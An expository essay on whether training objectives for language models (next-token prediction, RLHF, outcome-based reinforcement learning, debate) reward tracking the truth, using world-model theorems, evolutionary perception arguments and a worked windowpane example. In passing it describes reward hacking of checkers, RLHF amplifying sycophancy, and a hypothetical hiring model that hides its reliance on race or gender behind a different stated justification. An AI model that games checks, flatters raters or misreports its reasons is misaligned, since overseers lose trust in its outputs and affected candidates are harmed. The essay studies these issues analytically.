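# When Training Objectives Reward AI Models for Tracking the Truth

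## What does it mean for a model to track the truth?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first adjust the network's parameters until it predicts a huge corpus of human writing well. They then adjust them further so that its answers do well on some other measure, such as approval from human raters or the result of an automated check. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the training objective, and none of the usual objectives is truth. Yet trained models answer many factual questions correctly, presumably because an accurate picture of the world helps them do well on the training objective. How much it helps, and with what, may differ a lot between objectives.

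A system tracks the truth about some matter when its states or outputs would differ if the facts differed. The idea comes from epistemology, where Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on it. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* describes tracking theories as requiring a belief to be responsive to the truth by meeting two conditions, sensitivity and adherence. Sensitivity means that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Adherence means, roughly, that the person would still believe the claim if circumstances changed a little and it stayed true.

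A belief can be true without tracking the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* discusses a traveller who sees a mirage and concludes that there is water ahead. There happens to be water at that spot, so the belief is true, but the traveller would have held it even if there had been none.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement on knowledge. If it were one, a man could know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, since he would believe he wasn't deceived even if he were. This is a problem for a theory of what "knowledge" means, but sensitivity can still describe how one thing depends on another, which is all we need it for with a language model. The example also shows that tracking is relative to a range of alternatives. The man's belief that he has hands would change if he lost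 them in an accident, but not if a demon deceived him about them.

A language model's answers depend on the facts mostly through what other people have written. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, people would have written different things about it, and a model trained on their writing would give a different answer. When people would have written the same thing whatever the facts were, their writing can't make the model's answer depend on the facts.

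### Truth as a means

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that a language model might track the truth even if all it does is predict sequences of words. Some critics say this is impossible, but the paper responds that a system's goal does not settle how the system reaches it. In the paper's counterexample, evolution, natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal leaves behind, directly or through relatives. True belief is not part of that measure, yet humans track the truth in some domains and some of the time, as a by-product.

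*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, gives the example of an investor who cares only about her returns but still has beliefs about the firms she invests in, because her returns depend on them. The paper also quotes W. V. Quine's remark that creatures who reason badly from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

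Accuracy about a matter is instrumentally useful under an objective when it improves the score, which it doesn't always do. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* cites evolutionary models in which creatures gain by misperceiving the payoffs of a social interaction, and others in which a creature does better by not learning from its surroundings at all. So the reply to the critics refutes the claim that language models can't track the truth, but leaves nearly every other question open. Herrmann and Levinstein call truth-tracking in language models a live hypothesis, which seems to be about as much as the argument can support.

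### Building, using and reporting a world model

The investor profits from having good forecasts and trading on them, but not from publishing them. Training similarly rewards an AI model for having and using accurate information, usually in the form of a world model, but not for reporting it. A world model is an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change, which the AI model can use to make predictions or choices.

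People use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. There is more agreement that a world model can leave things out. Zhu compares it to a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures what matters for forecasting the weather. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to capture only the aspects of experience that suffice for useful prediction and control.

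Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a version that experimenters can test. They cut a network in two. The early part turns the input into internal activations, and the later part turns those activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, recovers from them a simplified description of the world's state. (Li and colleagues leave out how actions change the state, so their requirement is weaker than the definition above.)

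The definition includes further conditions to keep it from being trivial. An equally simple function must fail to recover the description from the raw input, since otherwise the network has done nothing to extract it. Such a function must also fail on the output, since otherwise the task more or less required the representation. Correct answers alone aren't enough, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences without containing a model of the game.

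An objective may reward a model for building a world model, for using it to produce outputs, and for reporting what it implies. A model can do some of these without doing the others.

A network can build a world model without using it. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activations fall into two blocks, with the world model in one block and the later layers using only the other. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, would find the world model, but erasing it would not change the network's output. To show that a network uses a representation, experimenters have to change it and check whether the output changes. They did this with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network produced negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive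 text when they fixed it at one.

A system can also use information without reporting it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and gives its reasons. The model might rely on a candidate's race or gender while its stated justification mentions only other things. In that case, the model has accurate information about the candidate and bases its recommendation on it, but a reader couldn't learn this from the justification.

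*Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, defines three related terms. A system is undeluded if it believes only true things, honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. An honest system with false beliefs will make false statements. These terms assume that the system has beliefs, which philosophers dispute for language models. The terms building, using and reporting require only that it has representations and outputs.

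### Four training objectives

**Next-token prediction.** Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a context c, the model assigns a probability q(v | c) to each possible next token v, and training lowers the expected log loss:

L = E[ −log q(v | c) ]

The loss is an average over the contexts and next tokens in the corpus. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) sets out the standard result that the average loss equals the entropy of the text, which is constant, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the text. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the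 model's probabilities exactly match those of the corpus.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probability forecasts that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true probabilities. The Brier score is another, with simpler arithmetic. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version, a person who announces probability x for a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from announcing 70%, 75 cents from announcing 50% and 70 cents from announcing 100%. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about the event it scores, which for a language model in this stage of training is the next token.

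A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance are true. Calibration is a weaker property than tracking the truth. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecast is the same on rainy days as on dry ones.

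**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People compare two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x. Developers then fit a reward model r, a network that gives every answer a number, so that differences between the numbers predict people's choices. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the better-scoring answer. Next, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model π to maximise

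E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the weight as 1/β instead, so there a larger β means a harder push toward reward. On either convention the facts affect the reward only by way of what people prefer. If the raters lean systematically one way, a reward model that fits them well will lean with them.

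**Outcome-based reinforcement learning.** A checker V looks at the model's output o for a problem q and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. It might compare a final number with a known answer, or run code against unit tests, which are small programs that try the code on particular inputs. Training maximises the expected pass rate:

J = E[ V(q, o) ]

As *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) shows, this is the probability that a sampled output passes the check, averaged over problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such rewards wherever a task permits them. A program gives the same score every time and uses almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation, and a model can learn to exploit its errors during training. Most open-ended requests for help can't be checked by such a program. Even when a task can be, a model may pass by exploiting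 a flaw in the check, which is called reward hacking.

Developers often apply several of these objectives to one model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which starts from a model pretrained on text, runs large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and finishes with a mixture of checkable and preference-based rewards. When a model is trained on several objectives, it can be hard to tell which one produced a given behavior.

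**Debate.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for questions that a human cannot judge unaided. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge who has read the exchange picks a winner. In the formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the payoffs are

first player: P(judge accepts); second player: 1 − P(judge accepts)

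The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". But the payoff depends on the judge's verdict, whether or not the judge applied that instruction well.

### What scores best and what training finds

An objective creates an incentive toward whatever solution would score best under it, but training may not reach that solution. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, and it can settle on a solution that is good but not the best. The network may also be unable to represent the best solution.

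Theorists of all these methods tend to acknowledge that training may not reach the optimum they describe. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a theorem about which differences between world states a next-token predictor must preserve to reach the lowest possible loss, but notes that the theorem does not guarantee where realistic training converges. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for the model that maximises penalised reward; the algorithms that developers run approximate it, given enough training and a flexible enough network. For debate, Irving and colleagues list finding the game's equilibrium through gradient descent as a separate hope. They worry about a cycle in which the players learn honesty, forget how to answer dishonest arguments and then lose to them.

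Training might leave a network with rules of thumb even when the optimum requires a world model. It might also produce a world model that the objective doesn't require, because a compact model was easier to find than a mass of memorised cases. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) attributes the outcome to the interaction between a bias toward low-complexity solutions, the proxy tasks used in training, and the network's architecture. A proof about the optimum therefore can't establish what a given model contains, and an experiment on one trained model can't establish what its objective would reward in the limit.

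### The window-pane question

Uneven panes in old windows were already uneven when glaziers fitted them. Many people believe these panes are thicker at the bottom because glass flows, but glass does not flow appreciably at room temperature.

Suppose a model trains on a corpus with many texts about whether glass flow explains the thick bottoms of old windowpanes. The numbers here are invented. Of these texts, 75% are casual and 25% are technical. The answer given is yes in 80% of the casual texts and 5% of the technical texts, and no in the rest. Suppose developers also recruit human raters to compare the model's answers, and seven in ten raters believe the answer is yes. The same question can also go to a program that checks answers against the correct one, or to a judge who hears a debate about it.

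The casual authors are mostly repeating what a tour guide told them, so they would probably write much the same thing if glass did flow. The technical authors rely on measurements, so their answer would change. The corpus therefore contains a common answer that does not track the truth and a rarer one that does, and style alone is usually enough to tell the two kinds of text apart.

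## When does success at a task require an accurate model of the world?

A model that only ever has to answer one question about old windowpanes can memorise the word "no", without any information about glass. If it must also predict whether a century-old telescope lens has kept its shape, and whether Roman glass jars have slumped on their shelves, a single fact about glass becomes more useful than a list of stored answers. Theorists have tried to work out how much information about the world a system needs to succeed at its tasks. Some of their results seem to show that accuracy is wasteful and others that it is unavoidable, mostly because the tasks they consider differ.

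### Fitness beats truth

A well-known argument that accuracy brings no advantage comes from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues. They imagine an organism that has to choose between territories or foods. It can't observe the true state of the world. It receives one of a limited number of sensations, each of which several world states could produce. Its choices still reflect how common each world state is, how likely each state is to produce each sensation, and how much fitness each state brings.

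The paper compares two strategies. "Truth" finds the single most probable world state behind each sensation, and picks the sensation whose most probable state has the highest fitness. "Fitness-only" averages fitness over all the states that could lie behind a sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the sensation with the highest average. The paper's example has three foods:

| Food | How common | Fitness | Chance of sensation 1 | Chance of sensation 2 |
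|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' theorem, sensation 1 comes from food B with probability 9/13, so Truth treats it as B, which has a fitness value of 4. Sensation 2 comes from food C with probability 3/5, so Truth treats it as C, which has a fitness value of 3. Truth therefore always picks sensation 1. This is the worse choice, because sensation 2 also has a one in five chance of coming from the very nutritious food A, which raises its average fitness to 6.6, compared with 5 for sensation 1.

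The theorem generalises this. Over all possible fitness functions and all possible frequencies of world states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a very large population, is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

where |X| is the number of different sensations. This is 80% for 11 sensations and 98% for 101. Fitness-only picks the highest average by definition, so Truth can at best tie with it, and the proof comes down to how often the two strategies have the same favourite sensation. Prakash and colleagues put this probability at 2/(|X| − 1), on the grounds that the fitness function and the frequencies could be anything. This step is doubtful, because both strategies use the same fitness values and the same probabilities, which should make them agree more often than unrelated choices would. If only one world state could lie behind each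 sensation, they would never disagree.

A bigger problem is that the name "Truth" is misleading. Someone who thinks a food is probably C, with a one in five chance of being A, has a more accurate picture than someone who simply thinks it is C. Fitness-only uses all of these probabilities, but Truth discards most of them. So the theorem mainly shows that ignoring uncertainty reduces fitness.

Part of the argument survives this objection. An organism that only ever faces this one choice can also do without the probabilities, because it needs only the numbers 5 and 6.6, or just the knowledge that sensation 2 is better. It could learn that by trial and error without representing the foods. Worden (2024) argues in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* that this sort of shortcut is available only when an animal has very few choices of action. An animal moving through space must constantly choose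 among a great many movements, and he thinks it needs a good model of its surroundings to choose well.

### The right information and the wrong information

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example in which a system does better with less information. The world is in one of four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left digit. One representation puts 00 and 01 in one category and 10 and 11 in another. It keeps one bit of information, narrowing four possibilities to two, and always allows the right answer.

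Another representation identifies 01 and 11 exactly but puts 00 and 10 in the same category. It keeps two bits half the time and one bit the other half, so 1.5 bits on average. But 00 and 10 have different left-hand digits, so any fixed answer for that category will be wrong about one of them. The best possible accuracy is 75%.

Cases like this are a minority even in the four-state world. There are 15 ways to sort four states into categories, and Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared every pair of them on three tasks and on mixtures of those tasks. The representation with more information did better in 296 comparisons, and the one with less did better in 60. (In the rest, the two had equal information or equal accuracy.)

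Researchers in reinforcement learning have turned the same point into a method. Some reinforcement learning agents plan with a learned model of their environment, and the usual way to train such a model is to make it predict everything the agent will observe. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that this approach ignores what the model is for, so the model may represent details that have no bearing on the task. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement. The value v(s) of a state s is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Planning methods improve their estimates of v by applying the Bellman update again and again:

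new v(s) = expected immediate reward + γ · Σ p(s′) v(s′)

Here p(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ under the policy the agent is considering, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if it produces the same updates as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

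A value-equivalent model can be false as well as incomplete. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A model that predicts the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the same value update, although that transition never happens. If the agent's goal changes so that the three states are worth 0, 10 and 0, in that order, the true expected value is still 5, but the model now gives 0.

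Each new policy or function can rule out models that passed before, and with enough of them only the true environment is left. For example, a function that is 1 at one state and 0 everywhere else tests the model's probability of reaching that state. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of several planning systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. These systems plan for one reward at a time, which is when a false model does the least harm.

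### Free information and multiple tasks

Removing distinctions from a representation can't raise the best score a system can get with it. If we split the category of 10 and 11 in the two-category representation that works for the left-hand digit, any rule that worked before still works, because the system can give the same answer for both halves. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 comparisons of this kind on single tasks. The finer representation allowed higher accuracy in 90 and the same accuracy in 45. They connect the argument to the statistician David Blackwell's 1953 work, which compares sources of information by the decisions they make possible. The 1.5-bit representation isn't a counterexample because it doesn't refine the 1-bit one. It loses the distinction the task needs, although it adds an irrelevant one.

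I. J. Good made a similar argument about evidence in 1967. Someone who looks at the evidence x before acting can choose the best action for each thing they might see, whereas someone who doesn't look has to choose one action for every case. Where u(a) is the payoff of action a,

E[ maxₐ E( u(a) | x ) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ u(a) ]

The two sides are equal when no evidence would change the decision. The inequality assumes that looking has no downside of its own and that the person interprets the evidence correctly.

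So free and accurate information never lowers the best attainable score, but that doesn't mean it raises the score. One reason to expect it to is that most systems have more than one task. In the four-state world, a system needs only two categories to name the left-hand digit, and a different two to name the right-hand digit. To answer both questions perfectly from a single representation, it has to distinguish all four states.

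*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. Eyes that showed moderately salty pools as green and all others as red would serve the frog well for laying eggs. The frog couldn't tell pools that were too fresh from pools that were too salty, which wouldn't matter for laying eggs but would be a serious handicap if it also ate larvae that live in fresh water.

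They tested the idea with simulated evolution. The simulated world had eleven resources in a fixed order, and each agent saw every resource as either red or green. A perceptual system counted as veridical if all the red resources were on one side of the order and all the green ones on the other. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents with random perceptual systems. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices between resources. It knew which payoff function applied to each choice and picked the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents that collected more had more offspring, which inherited their perceptual system with occasional mutations.

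With only one payoff function, a veridical system was the most common one at the end of 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Far fewer payoff functions were needed when they were very different from each other. With just two that barely overlapped, veridical systems were the most common at the end of every simulation, compared with about 10% of simulations when the two were almost identical.

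A "veridical" perceptual system in these simulations can do little more than separate large amounts from small ones, because it has only two colours. The result also depends on the agent using the same perceptual system for every task. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could devote a dimension to each task and remain non-veridical. A language model has thousands of dimensions, and its activations change with its instructions, so the simulations are weaker evidence about language models than about frogs.

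Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of the result. A fixed encoding sorts world states into internal categories, and each task f assigns a number to every state, which the system has to estimate from the category alone. Putting two states w₁ and w₂ in the same category adds to the expected error in proportion to

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[ ( f(w₁) − f(w₂) )² ]

where the average is over the tasks that the system faces. If no task treats the two states differently, merging them is free. If some tasks do, and they come up with any positive probability, then the best encoding keeps the states apart, provided that it has enough categories. When categories are scarce, it spends them on the distinctions that matter most to frequent or important tasks.

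Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality. With a single task, it permits the crude encodings of the fitness-beats-truth argument, and adding tasks can only increase the number of distinctions the best encoding makes. His theorem about next-token prediction has a similar form. Ecological veridicality seems to me the right way to reconcile the two sides, though "veridical" may be too strong a word for an encoding that can still merge any states its tasks don't separate.

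### The good regulator theorem

An older result, the good regulator theorem, seems to reach a stronger conclusion more easily. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970, and people usually cite it as proof that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of that system. On this reading, a thermostat that keeps a house comfortable must contain a model of the house.

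In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain why the theorem doesn't support this. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes a system's state as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which means it always does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret the mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But a deterministic policy may assign the same action to every state. Suppose the best way to keep a cellar dry is to leave a dehumidifier running all year. This policy is deterministic and optimal, but it contains no information about how damp the cellar is.

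### How an agent's choices reveal its environment

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that comes closer to what people wanted from the older one. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with a fixed probability P. They define a world model as a set of approximately correct values of P for every combination of s, a and s′.

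The agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or doing either of two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent can be imperfect, and its failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance on any goal up to depth n. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts when given different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities.

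To see how, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens with probability P when the robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot closes the door after each success and can't affect how often it opens, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely outcome. Suppose P is 0.7. When k is 6, the blue option has a 35% chance of success and the red option 65%, so a perfect robot presses red. When k is 7, the chances are 62% for blue and 38% for red, so it presses blue. The robot switches at the median number of openings, which is close to 10P. An observer who doesn't know P can raise k from 0 to 10, see the robot switch at 7, and conclude that the door opens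 about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole world model.

A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 20% it still has to switch at 7, because choosing a 38% chance over a 62% chance would fall too far short of the best. With a failure rate of 50% it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. The general bound on the error of the observer's estimate P̂ is

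|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ( (n − 1)(1 − δ) ) )

A goal with 100 pushes has depth 201, since each push involves two steps (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting a particular result) and the button adds one more. If P is 0.7 and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is off by at most 0.048. With 1,000 pushes, the estimate would be within 0.046 of P even if the robot's failure rate were 90%. This is because an outcome well on the wrong side of the median is so unlikely over 1,000 pushes that the robot must pick the right side to achieve even a tenth of the best possible success.

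Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

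### Random policies and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it can see the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that chooses its button by tossing a coin always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door.

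Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the agent is deterministic. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of r openings in a row and a run of s failures in a row, which have probabilities Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ. If the robot chooses optimally and prefers three openings in a row to one failure, then P³ ≥ 1 − P, so P is at least 0.68. If it also prefers one failure to four openings in a row, then P is at most 0.72, so two choices are enough to narrow P to a range about 0.04 wide.

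The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, and it is hard to see how such an agent could know anything about the world. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof refer to true states and have no time limit. After pressing its button, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right places, and it may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. The agent therefore needs only the probability that determines which button to press.

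If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in such a world might not need to know the transition probabilities at all, and a time penalty might also make the theorem false. So the extension explains little about how agents would come to know a world they can't see. Whoever trained an agent on the extension's goals would have to score it on facts it couldn't observe.

### What the theorems leave out

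Short-term goals don't require a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. If one lever opens a gate 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, an agent whose goal is to open the gate on its next move only has to identify the better lever. The exact probabilities start to matter when the agent has to choose between a sequence of uncertain steps and an alternative.

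An agent with narrow goals can also succeed without an accurate model of the world. The proof requires the agent to do well on the particular either-or goals that reveal each probability, and an agent with one fixed goal may never face them. Even an agent with a wide range of goals can plan without knowing which of two features of the environment causes the other, if the two always change together. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents do need a causal model if they have to cope with changes to the environment itself.

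It is also unclear whether an agent uses the world model that an observer can extract from its behaviour. Suppose an agent looked up its actions in a table that lists which button to press for every door and every k. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and the observer could calculate the doors' probabilities from its choices, but it would do no planning. Li and colleagues' definition excludes such lookup tables. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Testing whether an agent plans with its world model requires looking inside the agent, as experimenters have done with networks trained on the board game Othello.

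The table would soon become impractical, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A network that handles many long goals presumably computes its choices from something more compact. This inference is plausible, but it concerns storage and learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

A system can also have the information a task requires and fail to use it. In the four-state world, a system might distinguish all four states but name the left-hand digit when the task is to name the right-hand one, and so be correct only half the time. The theorems also do not cover what a system reports. An observer who knows how to interpret the robot's choices can infer how often the door opens, but the robot could give any answer if asked.

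### When accuracy pays

How accurate a model has to be depends on the variety of the tasks, the length of the horizon, the resources needed to represent the world and the penalty for errors. The theorems about agents leave out the resources needed, which matter a lot in practice. Mark and two colleagues (2010) argue that an organism can save time and energy by perceiving only what it needs to guide its behaviour. In their four-state world, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from accuracy for each bit that a representation keeps. If the task is to name the left-hand digit, a bit that records it raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, so it is worth keeping if the deduction is below 0.5. A second bit adds no accuracy. If half of the questions ask for the right-hand digit instead, the second bit raises average accuracy from 75% to 100%, so it is worth keeping if the deduction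 is below 0.25. More varied tasks can therefore justify keeping more bits.

Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as being 20 feet away. This error helps the animal survive, because fleeing too early only wastes some energy, while fleeing too late is fatal.

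But the animal may still be tracking the distance. If it registers every distance as two-thirds of the true one, its perceptions vary with the true distance as closely as accurate ones would. It could also get the same protection by perceiving 30 feet correctly and fleeing sooner. Unequal penalties favour cautious behaviour, but they favour a distorted representation only if the animal can't adjust its behaviour separately.

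Weak penalties are a greater threat to accuracy. Suppose the robot's door comes off its hinges once in every 1,000 pushes. With 100 pushes and a failure rate of 10%, the error bound for this event is 0.0033, more than three times the event's probability. The robot could behave as if the door never broke and still meet the required standard. It would need a better estimate if its goals involved many thousands of pushes, or if the penalty for a broken door were much larger than for an ordinary failure.

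## Does next-token prediction reward truth or only typical text?

Each context in a corpus is a slightly different task for a language model, so next-token prediction involves far more tasks than a frog or a robot faces. The argument about multiple tasks implies that this variety should favour an accurate model of the world. But each task is to predict what somebody wrote next, and people often write things that are false.

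### Forecasting what people write

Because log loss is a proper scoring rule for the next token, it rewards true beliefs about text. In the windowpane corpus, 75% of the texts are casual and 80% of these give the answer yes, while 25% are technical and only 5% of these do. A model that ignores the difference between the two kinds of text should give "yes" a probability of 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.6125. Its average loss on the answer is then

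−0.6125 ln 0.6125 − 0.3875 ln 0.3875 = 0.668 nats

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. If the model were instead certain of the correct answer, its loss would be infinite, because it would have ruled out something that most of the authors wrote.

A model that recognises the style of a text can achieve a lower loss. It gives "yes" a probability of 80% in casual texts, for an average loss of 0.500 nats, and 5% in technical texts, for an average loss of 0.199 nats. Over the whole corpus, the average is 0.75 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.199 = 0.425 nats. Recognising the style therefore reduces the loss by 0.243 nats per answer, more than a third of the original loss.

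So training rewards the model for storing the technical answer, which tracks the truth, and for keeping it separate from the casual one. But it rewards giving the technical answer only in technical text. In casual text, it rewards giving the wrong answer four times the probability of the right one. Someone who later asks the model about old windows in casual language may well get the wrong answer, even though the model has stored the right one.

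### Which distinctions a model needs

Dalla Riva's theorem about language models makes this precise. A world state w is any configuration of facts that could affect a text, including facts about its author. In state w, the next token after a context c has the distribution P_w(· | c). The model sorts world states into cells and treats all states in a cell alike. The theorem gives the lowest loss the model can reach with a given set of cells.

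For each cell, the best prediction is the average of the distributions of the states in it, weighted by how common those states are. If the true distribution is P_w and the prediction is this average, the expected loss is the entropy of P_w plus the KL divergence between the two. The entropies add up to a floor that no model can get below. The average of the KL divergences within a cell is called the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, and it measures how much the distributions differ from their own average. The result is

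lowest loss = H(Y | C, W) + E_c[ Σ_x π_x · JS_x(c) ]

where H(Y | C, W) is the entropy of the next token given the context and the world state, π_x is the probability of cell x, and JS_x(c) is the JS divergence of the distributions in that cell.

The second term, the excess loss, is zero if and only if the states in each cell lead to the same next-token distribution in essentially every training context. To reach the floor, a model therefore has to separate every pair of world states that the training text separates. It can separate other pairs too, but this doesn't lower the loss further. In the windowpane example, the excess loss is 0.243 nats for a model that puts casual and technical authors in the same cell.

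To extend the example to facts about the physical world, suppose people write about many hard-looking materials, half of which flow slowly at room temperature, as pitch does. Casual authors say that a material flows 80% of the time, whatever the material, and technical authors answer correctly 95% of the time. A model that recognises style but treats all the materials alike has a loss of 0.500 nats on casual texts and 0.693 on technical ones, for a weighted average of 0.549. A model that also separates the materials that flow from those that don't has an average loss of 0.425. The difference of 0.124 nats comes entirely from the technical texts. If every author were casual, the difference would be zero, and a model could reach the lowest possible loss while treating pitch and glass alike.

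### Weak and missing signals

Dalla Riva derives two ways in which a next-token predictor could fail to track the world. One is that it may drop distinctions that have only a small effect on text. He models this by adding a penalty of β for each nat of information that the cells carry. It is then worth splitting a cell into parts A and B only if

average JS divergence between A and B > β · h(λ)

where λ is the fraction of the cell that goes to A, and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, which is 0.693 nats for an even one. In the materials example, the split is worth making if β is below 0.178. If technical texts made up 1% of the corpus instead of 25%, the saving would shrink to 0.005 nats, and β would have to be below 0.007. A rare but reliable source might then have too little effect on the loss for the model to learn from it.

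Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this penalised loss. The penalty stands in for whatever limits a real network, such as its size or a bias toward simple solutions. But the result gives a reason to expect models to be worst at facts that leave faint local traces in text, even if they are important. His examples of such facts include whether a proof is valid and whether code is correct.

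The other failure concerns distinctions that the training text never reflects. A model can merge these without predicting that text any worse, and then make errors on questions that depend on them. Dalla Riva demonstrated this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on code in the programming language Lisp. He tested whether they predicted code with balanced brackets better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained on code without any brackets showed almost no difference (−0.002 on his measure). When 10% of the training code kept its brackets, the difference rose to 0.46, and when all of it did, to 0.78. The training code had no labels marking which brackets were balanced, so ordinary prediction was enough to teach the distinction once the text contained it.

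If a trained model responds identically to two world states in every possible context, no prompt will make it distinguish them. Letting the model reason at length before answering can help it use a distinction it already has, but it can't create a missing one.

### Truth or what technical authors write

Log loss rewards information about the facts only to the extent that the facts predict the text. In the materials example, a model can reach the lowest loss by separating materials that flow from those that don't, or equally by separating materials that technical authors describe as flowing from those they don't. If all the technical authors shared a mistake about some resin, the model would get a lower loss by predicting the mistake.

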